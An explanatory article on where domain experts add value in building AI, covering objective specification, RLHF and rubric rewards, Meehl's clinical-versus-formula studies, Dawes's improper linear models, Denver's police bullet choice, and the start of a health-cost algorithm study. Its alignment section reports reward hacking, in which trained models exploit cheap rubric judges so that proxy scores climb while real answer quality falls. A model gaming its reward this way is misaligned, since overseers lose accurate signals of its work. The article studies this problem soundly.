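# Where domain expertise adds value in training AI: specifying the objective or fitting the model

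## What it means to specify an objective and to fit a model to it

Machine learning is a way of building computer programs, called models, by adjusting them to examples instead of writing out every rule. Building a model involves two kinds of work. Specifying an objective means deciding what the model should predict or how it should behave, what counts as a correct example, and how to measure success. Fitting the model means setting its internal numbers, called weights, so that it scores well on that objective.

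Domain experts, people trained in the subject such as physicians or plant pathologists, can help both to specify the objective and to fit the model. Their time is scarce, so it matters how a project uses it. A pharmacist with one free afternoon could label two hundred examples or discuss with the engineers what the system is for, and one of these may be much more valuable than the other.

### Four stages of one project

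Suppose a hospital wants a model that answers patients' questions about their medicines. Its pharmacists could take part at four stages.

Problem framing means choosing what the model is for, such as explaining a medicine's leaflet in plain words or deciding which patients should ring a pharmacist the same day. If a pharmacist knows that patients seldom mention the painkillers they buy without a prescription, the task has to include asking about them.

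The team then chooses features or a rubric. A feature is a coded piece of information that the model uses as input, such as the patient's age, kidney function or other drugs. If the model writes free text, the team also needs a way to grade it, such as a rubric, which is a list of criteria that can be checked separately and are usually weighted. One criterion might be that the answer warns against taking ibuprofen with warfarin.

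Labels are recorded answers for individual examples. A pharmacist might go through 5,000 old questions and mark each one "safe" or "ring today". Evaluation means choosing what counts as evidence that the model works. The hospital could count how often the model agrees with the pharmacist on questions not used in training, or it could count admissions for drug reactions over the following year. These measures can give different results, because a model could agree with the pharmacist nearly every time without preventing any admissions.

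Real projects do not move through these stages in order. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) drew on six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team and found that the problem stayed negotiable throughout. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare, who mostly built their targets from existing records. They wanted targets that were valid and that a model could predict, and they sometimes replaced one that a model could not predict, so the difficulty of fitting a model can change the objective.

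### The same split in symbols

Take the version of the hospital's model that sorts questions into "safe" and "ring today". Call the information about one case $x$ and the correct answer $y$. The model is a function $f$ that turns $x$ into a guess, $f(x)$. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) sets up prediction in much this way, and adds that to call a prediction good one must first put a number on quality. Let $S(f(x), y)$ be that number, the score for one guess. With $m$ labelled cases, fitting is the search for

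$$\hat{f} = \arg\max_{f \in F} \; \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} S(f(x_i), y_i),$$

that is, for the function with the highest average score out of some family of functions $F$.

People choose everything in that line except $\hat{f}$, which the computer finds. They decide what $x$ records, what $y$ stands for, which cases to include and how $S$ assigns scores. Engineers do the human part of fitting by choosing the family $F$ and the search method.

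Changing $S$ can change which model scores best, even when the data and the search stay the same. Suppose 10 out of 100 questions are dangerous. One candidate model answers "safe" every time and gets 90 right. Another catches all 10 dangerous questions but tells 15 patients to call when they don't need to, so it gets 85 right. If $S$ gives one point for a correct guess and zero for a wrong one, the first model averages 0.90 and the second 0.85. If a pharmacist insists on deducting ten points for each missed danger, the first model drops to −0.10 and the second stays at 0.85.

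*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017) describes the standard way of designing a learning algorithm as first defining mathematically what it should do, then working out how to do it. The researchers also used real records from 43,303 university students to predict early grades from nine entrance-exam scores. Linear regression, a neural network and a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) fit the data in quite different ways, but all predicted grades too high for men and too low for women. When the researchers wrote a limit on that difference into the objective, their own algorithms kept the average errors for the two groups within 0.05 grade points of each other, with about 95% probability.

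Labels help both to specify an objective and to fit a model to it. When a pharmacist marks a question "ring today", she shows by example what the hospital means by danger, which specifies part of the objective. Her labels are also the data for fitting the model, and she can supply thousands of them without any say in what the model is for.

This double role makes mistakes in labels hard to see. Passi and Barocas discuss using arrests as a proxy for crime, that is, a measurable stand-in for the thing actually wanted. A model trained on arrest records reproduces whatever bias went into the arrests. If the test records come from the same process, the model's test score measures how well it predicts arrests, and the data don't show when it is wrong about crime.

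### Training language models after pretraining

A large language model, the kind behind a chatbot, first learns, in pretraining, to predict the next word (strictly, the next word fragment) in an enormous body of text. Nobody has to label anything, because the text itself supplies the next word. The pretrained model is not yet an assistant, and Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that it may respond to "What is the capital of France?" with more questions about capitals.

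In post-training, engineers first train the model on sample questions with good answers, which teaches it the format. In the classic method, human raters then compare answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from tens of thousands of these choices to score any answer, with higher scores for answers that raters would probably prefer. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Engineers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

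Here the reward model serves as the scoring function $S$, and it is itself fitted, with the raters' choices as labels, so nobody has to write down what "better" means. A pharmacist who only picks between pairs of answers has specified something, but neither she nor the engineers could say exactly what she has specified.

In mathematics and programming, a simple checker can often replace the reward model by comparing an answer with a known solution or running the code. Advice about medicines cannot be checked this way, so for such tasks developers have turned to rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria. A model judge (a language model that grades another model's responses) decides which criteria an answer meets, and the weighted share becomes the reward. According to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), this approach depends heavily on the quality of the judge.

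Grading with a model is attractive partly because it costs less. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human comparison costs roughly a dollar or more, while a judgment by a strong model costs less than a cent. An expert can write a rubric once and leave the grading to a model, though developers often have a model write the rubric too.

### Why a wrong objective is an alignment problem

AI safety researchers call a system aligned when it does what people actually want from it. $S^*$ is the score that would capture what the hospital wants, which nobody can compute. $S$ is the score used in training, and fitting works only from $S$. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls a reward misspecified when it fails to preserve the true objective's order of preference. If $S$ ranks a long, soothing answer above a short one telling the patient to ring today, a better optimiser will produce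 more long, soothing answers.

This differs from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and fails on new ones. Here, as Lambert explains, the model does improve at what the score measures, but "the metric itself was never quite right". More examples of the same kind do not help, and a more capable model may not help either. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) reports experiments in which the proxy reward rose with model size while the true reward fell, sometimes suddenly.

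Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, observed this with medical questions. They trained a small open model using a cheap judge that graded its answers against rubrics. Every 20 training steps, that judge and a stronger one, which costs twenty times as much to run, graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Both scores rose at first. Around step 240, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the cheap judge's kept climbing to 72%. At step 600, the stronger judge's score was still below its peak. The stronger judge is also a language model and can be wrong, but a constant bias in either judge could not make one score fall while the other rose.

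A model can earn undeserved credit because the judge makes errors or because the rubric has gaps. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates the two causes. With a weak judge on medical questions, the share of newly earned credit that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected grew from 39% to 65% over training. With a strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. But even with the strong judge, judges who graded by the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges who graded without it preferred the model from before training. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise. Better grading had not made up for what the rubric left out, and a domain expert might be expected to notice that kind of omission.

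### Who contributes, and where

Besides domain experts, machine-learning practitioners and the people affected can contribute. Practitioners know how data, scores and training procedures behave. The people affected, who in the hospital's case are the patients, know what they need from an answer and what happens when they act on it. One person can belong to more than one of these groups.

Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, followed a university team for twelve weeks as it built a chatbot to advise instructors on teaching. Three developers did the technical work, and a scholar from the university's teaching centre set the requirements. The domain experts were the centre's consultants, who supplied example conversations and helped write the evaluation criteria. They tired of the repetitive tasks. Some also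 struggled to design criteria because they knew little about AI, so specifying a subject for a machine evidently takes more than knowing it well.

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that everyone affected by a system has a stake in each stage, from whether to build it to the labels and the training objective. Their argument is conceptual and not supported by a trial. Current practice is far from this. A review of tools for responsible AI, *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (2025), found very few for affected communities, particularly at the early stages.

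*What Makes An Expert?* (Díaz and Smith, 2024) provides the best count of where projects use experts, based on a review of 112 publications on machine-learning systems. Experts or non-experts took part in data collection, typically labelling, in 39 of them, algorithm design in 43, and evaluation in 33. Algorithm design included choosing variables and building structured descriptions of a field's knowledge. Experts less often helped with feature engineering, which turns raw information into useful inputs, or with deciding which information was relevant to a prediction. They helped to formulate the problem in only four instances. An earlier version of the review, *(Re)Defining Expertise in Machine Learning Development* (2023), covered 96 papers and found two in which an expert helped to decide what the system should do.

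The review also gives a reason to be careful about who counts as an expert. In one project it describes, community members and graduate students of social work labelled Twitter posts that might predict violence. The community members recognised gang-related details that the students missed, even though community members had trained the students for the task. Of the 112 publications, 51 did not explicitly define expertise.

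Díaz and Smith searched paper titles in a computer-science bibliography, so their figures are a snapshot. The figures also show where developers used experts, which may not be where experts help most. Problem formulation could be rare in the counts because experts have little to add there, or because hardly anyone asks them to help with it.

### Swapping one stage at a time

Deciding between those explanations requires changing who supplies one stage, holding the rest fixed, and measuring the result against something independent of the contributor. For example, the hospital could train two copies of its model on the same questions by the same procedure, using a rubric written by pharmacists for one and by engineers for the other, and then compare admissions for drug reactions under each model.

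*Rubricon* (2026) reports an experiment of nearly this form. It compares training rubrics from a new automatic method with those from a rival method on 1,204 health prompts, keeping the model, training recipe and evaluation the same. On 500 held-out prompts, graded against rubrics written by experts, the new method's rubrics led to higher scores at every checkpoint. The expert rubrics provide a measure separate from the training rubrics, but the same model judge graded answers in both training and the final evaluation. A model that had learned to produce answers this judge scores highly would therefore have kept that advantage in the evaluation.

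Independence is the hardest condition to meet. If pharmacists write the training rubric and other pharmacists grade the results, the pharmacists' version has an advantage because both groups learned the same idea of a good answer. Judging the results by a real-world outcome, when one exists, avoids this problem. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared clinicians with formulas, and some of them used such outcomes, such as students' later grades.

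## Clinicians against formulas: what experts notice and how they combine it

Meehl's book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, examines whether a trained specialist or a formula better predicts what people will do, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend on parole. In clinical prediction, the specialist reviews the information and reaches a judgment informally. In mechanical prediction, a fixed rule turns the information into a prediction, so two people with the same record always get the same one. Meehl focused mainly on actuarial rules, which are mechanical rules based on how often an outcome occurred in past cases.

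A specialist making a prediction both decides which facts about the case matter and combines them into an answer. In machine learning, choosing the facts is usually part of specifying the objective, and combining them is usually part of fitting the model. Psychologists who followed Meehl found ways to measure the two jobs separately.

### Meehl's question and the evidence

Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, explains that Meehl limited his question to problems with a short list of possible outcomes, such as "reoffends" and "does not". The specialist and the formula had to have the same information, which could include interviews or a clinician's impressions if they were recorded in coded form. The researcher then compared their average success over many cases. Meehl thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions.

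The earliest comparison that Meehl found dates from 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess, working with the Illinois parole board, listed 21 factors, including a prisoner's age, his type of offence and whether he had ever held a job. Burgess gave each man one point for every favourable factor. Of the 68 men with at least 16 points, one committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

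Two prison psychiatrists also classified the prisoners. Their predictions that a man would keep to his parole were right 85% and 80% of the time, compared with 86% for the formula. Their predictions of a violation were right 30% and 51% of the time, compared with 51% for the formula. The formula only matched the better psychiatrist on each type of prediction, but it classified everyone, while the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain" in hard cases.

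Meehl reviewed about twenty studies of this kind. Kahneman and Klein note in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that the formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had and still predicted better in almost every case.

Recht summarises two later meta-analyses, which pooled many more comparisons from separate studies. William Grove and colleagues collected 136 comparisons in 2000. The formula was ahead by about five percentage points or more in 46% of them, the two methods were within about five points of each other in 48%, and clinicians were clearly ahead in fewer than 6%. In 2006, Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues found that 52% of 48 comparisons favoured the formula, 38% were about even and 10% favoured the clinician.

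Formulas therefore do not always beat experts. In a large share of comparisons the two tied, and a tie favours the formula mainly because it is cheaper to run. The formulas' advantage is also weaker in parts of medicine. In the few direct comparisons between doctors and rules that help them diagnose a particular illness, the rule has seldom done better.

For jobs and education the gap is larger. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 studies and measured how closely predictions correlated with later outcomes, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For job performance, formulas averaged .44 and experts .28. For student grades the averages were .58 and .48, and for promotion .42 and .36. For other academic outcomes, such as finishing a degree, the two were nearly equal (.47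 and .46).

Many of the experts knew the job and the organisation well, and often had information about the applicants that the formula did not use. With the strictest correction for overfitting, the formula's lead disappeared for two of the five kinds of outcome, though the experts did not move ahead on either. The experts did better in some samples. In one group of 38 students, faculty ratings reached .74 and the formula .54, but the faculty had also seen a measure that the formula left out.

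### Building a model of the expert

These averages show that experts often lose to a formula, but not which of the two jobs the experts do badly. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes reviewed studies that help answer this by comparing formulas whose weights came from different sources.

A linear model multiplies each variable by a weight and adds up the results. Dawes calls the model "proper" if its weights come from a statistical procedure, such as regression, that fits known outcomes as closely as possible. An "improper" model gets its weights some other way, such as by guessing them, setting them all equal or drawing them at random.

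One of his main examples is a 1970 study by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg. It used records of 861 psychiatric patients who had taken the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire that produces 11 scores. Hospitals later diagnosed each patient as neurotic or psychotic, using fuller information. Goldberg gave the scores to 29 clinical psychologists and asked them to predict each diagnosis. On average, their predictions correlated .28 with the diagnoses.

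Goldberg then built a formula for each psychologist by running a regression of her predictions on the 11 scores, which estimated how much weight she gave to each score. The formula was fitted only to her predictions, not to the diagnoses. Psychologists call this procedure bootstrapping (it is unrelated to the resampling method of the same name in statistics). On average, the formulas' predictions correlated .31 with the diagnoses, and 26 of the 29 formulas did better than the psychologists they imitated.

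It seems odd that a copy should beat the original, but a short calculation explains it. Each of the psychologist's predictions is the sum of what her formula would give and some deviation from it. Let $R$ be the correlation between her predictions and those of her formula, which falls below 1 when she deviates. If the deviations are unrelated to the true diagnoses, then

$$r_{\text{psychologist}} = R \times r_{\text{formula}},$$

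where each $r$ is a correlation with the diagnoses. With $R = .80$ and a formula that reaches .40, the psychologist reaches only .32.

According to Kuncel and colleagues, research on many kinds of judgment has found that deviations like hers add little or nothing to accuracy. They could help her beat her formula if she noticed combinations of scores that a simple sum misses, but much of the deviation is noise. As Kahneman and Klein point out, people often judge the same case differently when they see it twice, while a formula gives the same answer both times.

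In 1974 Dawes and a colleague, Bernard Corrigan, had tested another possible explanation for why bootstrapping works, that the formula captures the psychologist's expertise and removes only the noise. For each set of data they made 10,000 formulas, deciding in advance whether each variable should count for or against the outcome and then drawing the size of its weight at random. In Goldberg's data the random formulas averaged .30, almost the same as the models of the psychologists. Equal weights did better, at .34. The particular weights that the psychologists had learned over their careers added very little accuracy.

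A regression on the real diagnoses did best, reaching .46 on patients whose records were not used to fit it. None of the 29 psychologists matched it, and only five beat a formula with equal weights.

Dawes gives the same comparison for several other studies. In two of them, graduate students at Illinois and Oregon predicted the first-year grades of 90 other students from ten variables, such as test scores and ratings by classmates. In a third, an admissions committee's ratings served as predictions of how the faculty would later rate the students.

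| What the judges predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Grades, judged by Illinois students | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Grades, judged by Oregon students | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |

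The human figures warrant some caution. The judges of grades were students and had no long experience of admissions. The committee's .19 comes from only 23 of the 111 students in that study, because the committee had changed its rating scale from year to year.

### Why rough weights work so well

Random and equal weights do well because formulas with quite different weights often give similar answers. Let $X$ and $Y$ be two test scores, uncorrelated with each other and rescaled so that each has a variance of 1. One psychologist thinks $Y$ matters twice as much and uses $X + 2Y$. Another thinks the opposite and uses $2X + Y$. The covariance of the two sums is $(1 \times 2) + (2 \times 1) = 4$, and each sum has a variance of $1^2 + 2^2 = 5$. Their correlation is therefore

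$$\frac{4}{\sqrt{5}\sqrt{5}} = .80.$$

The psychologists disagree by a factor of four about the relative importance of the scores, yet they rank people in much the same order. If $X$ and $Y$ are correlated at .50, as two ability tests might be, the agreement rises to .93.

Equal weights are a safe compromise between different possible weightings. $X + Y$ correlates .95 with $X + 2Y$. If $X + 2Y$ is the best possible formula and correlates .50 with the outcome, equal weights still correlate .47 with it. Dawes calls this a "flat maximum", meaning that large changes in the weights near the best ones make little difference to the predictions.

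A wrong sign does far more damage. Someone who believes that $Y$ counts against the outcome and uses $X - 2Y$ gets predictions that correlate −.60 with those of $X + 2Y$. So knowing whether each variable counts for or against the outcome is much more important than knowing its exact weight.

Adding up features can predict a value well even when the true rule is not a sum. In a 1961 experiment by Yntema and Torgerson, people estimated the values of ellipses that differed in size, shape and greyness. The experimenters had calculated the true values by multiplying these features in pairs and adding the products. A sum of the three features correlated .97 with the true values. People's estimates correlated .84, even though they learned the right answer after every trial.

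Weights can still matter when there are enough data to find good ones. In Goldberg's study, replacing the psychologists' judgments with equal weights raised the correlation by .06, and replacing equal weights with the regression raised it by another .12. The study had 861 patients and 11 variables, or about 78 patients per variable. The studies of grades had only nine students per variable, and the regression did slightly worse than equal weights. Dawes says a regression may need 15 or 20 cases per variable before it does better than equal weights on new cases.

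This is a reason for a team with plenty of recorded outcomes to fit the weights to the data. A team with few outcomes can use equal weights. Neither team gains much by asking experts for precise weights.

### What the experts contributed

Hillel Einhorn's 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease tested separately how well the same doctors noticed relevant features and how well they combined them. The doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients, all of whom later died. They coded particular features of each biopsy, then rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings barely correlated with how long the patients lived, and some of the correlations went in the wrong direction. But when Einhorn put the coded features into a regression, they did predict survival.

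The regression had an advantage because Einhorn fitted it to the survival times, while he had asked the doctors to rate severity, not to predict survival. But the doctors' codings contained information about survival that was mostly missing from their overall ratings.

Dawes concluded that people, especially experts, are good at choosing and coding variables but bad at combining them. He and Corrigan had already written that the whole skill lies in finding the right variables and adding them up. Dawes compared this with chess, where a grandmaster considers no more moves than a weaker expert does but knows which ones to consider.

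His example of bad combining is a choice between two applicants to graduate school. One scored 750 on the entrance exam and has an average grade of 3.3, and the other has 680 and 3.7. Most people would agree that a strength in one measure should make up for a weakness in the other, but the scales are hard to compare. Among serious applicants, exam scores run from about 500 to 800 and grades from 3.0 to 4.0, so the first applicant's lead on the exam is 23% of the usual range and the second's lead in grades is 40%. A formula does this conversion every time, while a committee member reading a folder probably does not.

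### Whether a search of the data would choose better variables

The second half of this conclusion, that people combine information badly, has strong support, but the first half has much less. To show that experts choose variables better than a computer search does, a researcher would need to compare two formulas on new cases. One would use variables picked by experts and the other variables picked by a search from a large pool, with the weights set the same way in both. None of the studies Dawes describes does this.

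The later meta-analysis doesn't fill the gap, because Kuncel and colleagues deliberately left out results for formulas whose variables researchers had selected by checking them against the outcome. Such a check can pick up chance patterns and make a formula look better than it is, so leaving these results out made the comparison with human judges fairer.

The 29 psychologists in Goldberg's study also worked with variables they had not chosen, the 11 scores of an existing questionnaire. Each score measures how closely a person's answers resemble those of patients with a particular disorder, so patient data had already helped define the variables.

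Loan officers chose their own variables in a 1976 study by Robert Libby. They asked for five financial ratios and used them to judge which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The 43 officers classified an average of 44.4 firms correctly, and models of their judgments averaged 43.3. Dawes knew of no other published failure of bootstrapping.

Goldberg reanalyzed Libby's data and noticed that many of the ratios had very lopsided distributions, with a few extreme values. After he rescaled them and rebuilt the models, 72% of the models beat their officers, whereas Libby had found that 77% of the officers beat their models. The bankers had known which ratios to ask for, but Goldberg, a psychologist with statistical training, coded them better. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 48 of the 60 firms correctly, better than either the officers or the models, though a lead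 of three or four firms could be luck in a sample that small.

The studies do show that the chosen variables were good enough for simple addition to work, as long as someone knew their directions. If Dawes and Corrigan had also drawn the signs of their random formulas at random, each formula would have been as likely as the one with every sign reversed, which has the opposite correlation, so the average correlation would have been zero. In Goldberg's data, knowing the signs raised it to .30. But a layperson could guess that students with good grades will go on getting good grades, and these studies did not test whether laypeople could have supplied the variables and signs as well as experts.

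Experts probably have the greatest advantage over a search when data are scarce. If a team tests 100 useless variables at the usual 5% significance threshold, about five will appear to predict the outcome by chance. An expert may be able to reject those five as implausible before anyone collects data. With many thousands of cases, a search can reject them without an expert's help.

A search also cannot use facts that nobody recorded. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1993 study by Crandall and Getchell-Reiter of nurses who cared for newborns in intensive care. The nurses could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but their knowledge was tacit, and at first they could not explain how they did it. The researchers asked them about specific incidents and compiled a list of signs from their answers. Some were not yet in the medical or nursing literature, and a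 few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

Searching existing hospital records could not have revealed a sign that the records left out. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, and researchers used them in a training programme. This is better evidence that experts are especially good at finding variables than anything in the comparisons between clinicians and formulas, although it does not show how the nurses would compare with a formula that used the same signs.

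### The broken leg

A specialist may also know something about a particular case that makes the formula's prediction clearly wrong. Meehl's example was a Professor Glotz, who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays. A formula predicts that he will go this Friday, but a clinician who knows he has just broken his leg predicts that he will stay at home.

Meehl accepted that clinicians can notice such things but replied, as Recht explains, that someone should record how often they are right when they depart from the formula. Suppose a clinician overrules a yes-or-no formula in 100 cases, each time for a reason she finds convincing, and is right in 40. The formula would have been right in the other 60, so she would have done better to follow the formula every time.

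The available results suggest that people make too many exceptions to formulas. Many of the experts in the studies that Kuncel and colleagues pooled had extra information about the applicants, yet they still predicted less well than formulas on average. A broken leg is a good reason to override a prediction that someone will go to the cinema, because everyone understands its effect. An interviewer impressed by an applicant's confidence has much weaker grounds for an exception.

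The specialist's observations are still useful. If she keeps noticing a fact that the formula lacks, the team can record it for every case and add it as a variable. She then improves the specification, and fitting the formula to the data determines how much the fact should count. This is harder with very rare facts, because there are too few past cases to estimate their effect. For those, it makes sense to let the specialist overrule the formula and to check the results, as Meehl proposed.

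### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that professionals make predictable errors, while Gary Klein had studied experts whose intuition worked. They wrote their article together to find out where they disagreed, and found that they mostly agreed. They argue that the likely quality of an intuitive judgment depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had the opportunity to learn its regularities. Learning them requires reasonably quick and clear feedback on whether earlier judgments were right.

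The fire crew commanders Klein studied are a favourable case. They usually thought of only one plan, though he had expected them to compare two. They recognised the kind of fire from long experience, imagined how the plan would work and changed it if they foresaw a problem. Chess also meets the conditions. Researchers estimate that a master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which take about ten years of serious play to acquire.

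Early in his career, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt strongly that he knew how each would perform. Figures from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he was just as confident about the next candidate. He called this the illusion of validity. An expert's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether her judgment meets the two conditions.

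These conditions help explain why clinical psychologists did badly in Meehl's contests. A psychologist who predicts how a patient will behave over several years may never learn what happened. But good conditions do not guarantee that a person will beat a formula. The people who valued ellipses had a perfectly regular rule to learn and got the answer after every trial. They became quite accurate, but simple addition was still more accurate.

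The cases favourable to experts also rest on a different kind of evidence. Researchers who study firefighters mostly identify experts by their reputation among colleagues and their history of success. They seldom compare the experts' judgments with those of a formula given the same information, and at a fire there is no time to code that information. So Klein's results are good evidence that experts notice important things and act well on them, but they don't contradict Meehl's.

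### How the scoring settles the contest

Recht accepts Meehl's finding and argues that it follows almost automatically from the way Meehl set up the question. Suppose that the outcome is either 1 or 0, and that everyone with the same recorded data $x$ must get the same prediction $p_x$. Let $w_x$ be the share of all the people who have data $x$, and $q_x$ the share of that group whose outcome is 1. With $S$ again as the score for one prediction, the average score is

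$$\sum_x w_x \left[ (1 - q_x)\, S(p_x, 0) + q_x\, S(p_x, 1) \right].$$

The average is highest when each $p_x$ makes its bracket as large as possible. Each bracket contains only the scoring rule, the prediction $p_x$ and the rate $q_x$. So once someone has fixed the data and the scoring rule, the best prediction depends only on how often the outcome occurs among people with the same data.

If 100 prisoners have identical records and 30 of them will reoffend, the most accurate policy based on those records is to predict that none will, which is right for 70 of them. A psychologist might find this crude and try to treat the men as individuals by picking out the 30 who seem most dangerous to her. If her impressions are unrelated to who reoffends, she can expect to be right about 9 of those 30 and 49 of the other 70, for a total of 58, which is 12 fewer than if she had made the same prediction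 for everyone.

Recht calls this "metrical determinism", because the choice of metric determines the best way to act. The argument explains a good deal, but it has two limits. First, the true rates are known only afterwards, so a real formula has to estimate them from past cases. Populations change, and Recht notes that rules can become inaccurate within a few years unless someone keeps updating them. Second, the argument assumes that the psychologist uses only the recorded data. If she can see something useful that nobody recorded, she could in principle do better than any formula without it. The evidence that experts rarely manage this comes from the studies, not from the algebra.

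People still have to choose the data, the outcome and the scoring rule. A doctor or judge may care about benefits to the person in front of her that the score leaves out, and Recht worries that organisations will lose sight of these benefits when they remove her discretion. She could instead use her knowledge to help choose the outcome and score, but the studies in this tradition rarely tested that choice. They used convenient outcomes, such as first-year grades, and compared how well experts and formulas predicted them.

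Dawes considered what to do when the outcome that matters cannot be measured in time. A psychology department might want students who will have fulfilling careers, but it would have to wait at least twenty years after they graduate to find out, so it has no outcome data for fitting a regression. He suggested choosing variables that probably correlate positively with the outcome and adding them with equal weights, much as researchers did when Denver's police had to choose a new bullet.

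## Choosing what to aim at: the Denver police bullet and a health-cost algorithm

In 1974 the Denver Police Department wanted to replace its round-nosed handgun bullet because people hit by one were too often still able to shoot back. The chief recommended a hollow-point bullet, which flattens on impact. The department expected it to stop people more reliably, penetrate less deeply and ricochet less. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and others objected that it was an outlawed "dum-dum" bullet and would cause far worse injuries. A proposed bill, *Ordinance to Prohibit the use of hollow-pointed ammunition by Denver Police* (1974), would have banned it.

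Other American cities were having the same argument. According to a 1975 federal report, *An Evaluation of Police Handgun Ammunition*, opponents said international rules banned such bullets in war, and defenders replied that the traditional police bullet broke the same rules. Some medical examiners saw no difference between the wounds the two types of bullet caused, but few people knew of their view or accepted it.

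### Two groups doing each other's jobs

Both sides in Denver called on ballistics experts and argued for or against particular bullets. This confused two questions: how much extra injury to a suspect is acceptable to protect an officer, which is a matter of values, and what a given bullet does when it hits a body, which is a matter of fact.

The psychologist Kenneth Hammond and his colleague Leonard Adelman stepped in to help, and published their account in 1976. They concluded that policymakers were acting as unqualified ballistics experts and ballistics experts were acting as poor policymakers, according to *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018).

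Hammond and Adelman had each group return to its own job. The policymakers supplied three dimensions for judging a bullet: stopping effectiveness (the chance that someone hit in the torso could not return fire), the chance of serious injury, and the chance of harm to bystanders. The ballistics experts rated the bullets on each dimension.

The ratings showed that a bullet could stop people more effectively without injuring them more. Dawes reports that stopping effectiveness was related mainly to the width of the entry wound, while serious injury and harm to bystanders were related to how deeply the bullet penetrated. The policymakers could not agree on how to weight the dimensions, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal weights. With these weights, they found a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the old one and was less likely to injure suspects or bystanders. It was also less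 likely to cause injury than the bullet the department had first recommended. The city council and the other parties accepted it, and the police began to use it.

Equal weights favored avoiding harm over stopping effectiveness, because the ratings for serious injury and for harm to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated. Counting them separately gave about two-thirds of the total weight to avoiding harm and one-third to stopping effectiveness. If the policymakers had listed them as one dimension, the split would have been half and half. Deciding how to divide up the concerns is itself a value judgment, and people can easily make it without noticing.

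### What the ratings could settle

Dawes adds in a footnote that only eight of the bullets were undominated. One bullet dominates another if it is at least as good on both stopping effectiveness and avoiding harm, and better on one of them. The invented scores below, out of 100, show why this matters. The last three columns are weighted averages, each using different weights.

| Bullet | Stopping | Avoiding harm | Equal weights | Stopping counts triple | Avoiding harm counts triple |
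|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 30 | 60 | 75 | 45 |
| B | 74 | 66 | 70 | 72 | 68 |
| C | 40 | 84 | 62 | 51 | 73 |
| D | 60 | 56 | 58 | 59 | 57 |
| E | 36 | 60 | 48 | 42 | 54 |

Bullet B does less harm than D and stops people better, so D cannot win under any weights that give both dimensions some importance. The same goes for E. D might still do well at a public hearing, because it does less harm than A and stops people better than C, which makes it sound like a fair compromise. People who disagree bitterly about officers and suspects can still agree to drop D and E using only the ballistics ratings. Choosing among A, B and C depends on what they value, and knowing about ballistics gives nobody a better claim to make that choice.

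The list of dimensions also affects which bullets remain in consideration. If the city also cared about price, and D were the cheapest, B would no longer dominate D. Policymakers who leave a concern off the list can rule out an option before anyone has weighed its merits.

Denver is a single case, and it mainly shows that the procedure can produce agreement. The evidence for the new bullet's advantages was the experts' ratings, not counts of injuries in later shootings. The domain experts also did not frame the problem. People without their training decided what to ask them, and the experts supplied something closer to labels.

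### A model that predicted cost well

The parties in Denver at least knew they disagreed about the goal. In machine learning, a team may choose a target because the data are available, and the choice may seem so reasonable that nobody objects.

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to pick out the patients who would gain most. By industry estimates, they apply such tools to roughly 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used.

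Ideally the software would predict how much each patient would benefit from the programme. That is hard to learn from past records, which never show how the same patient would have done both with and without the extra help. Health systems therefore use need as a proxy for benefit, assuming that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. The developer in turn used a patient's total medical costs in the following year as a proxy for need.

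The researchers had the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. They also had the algorithm's inputs, risk scores and training target, whereas outsiders who study commercial algorithms usually have to guess how they work. Because the researchers had the patients' later medical records too, they could compare the scores with health as well as with cost.

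The algorithm looked fair as a predictor of cost. It did not use race as an input, and Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients.

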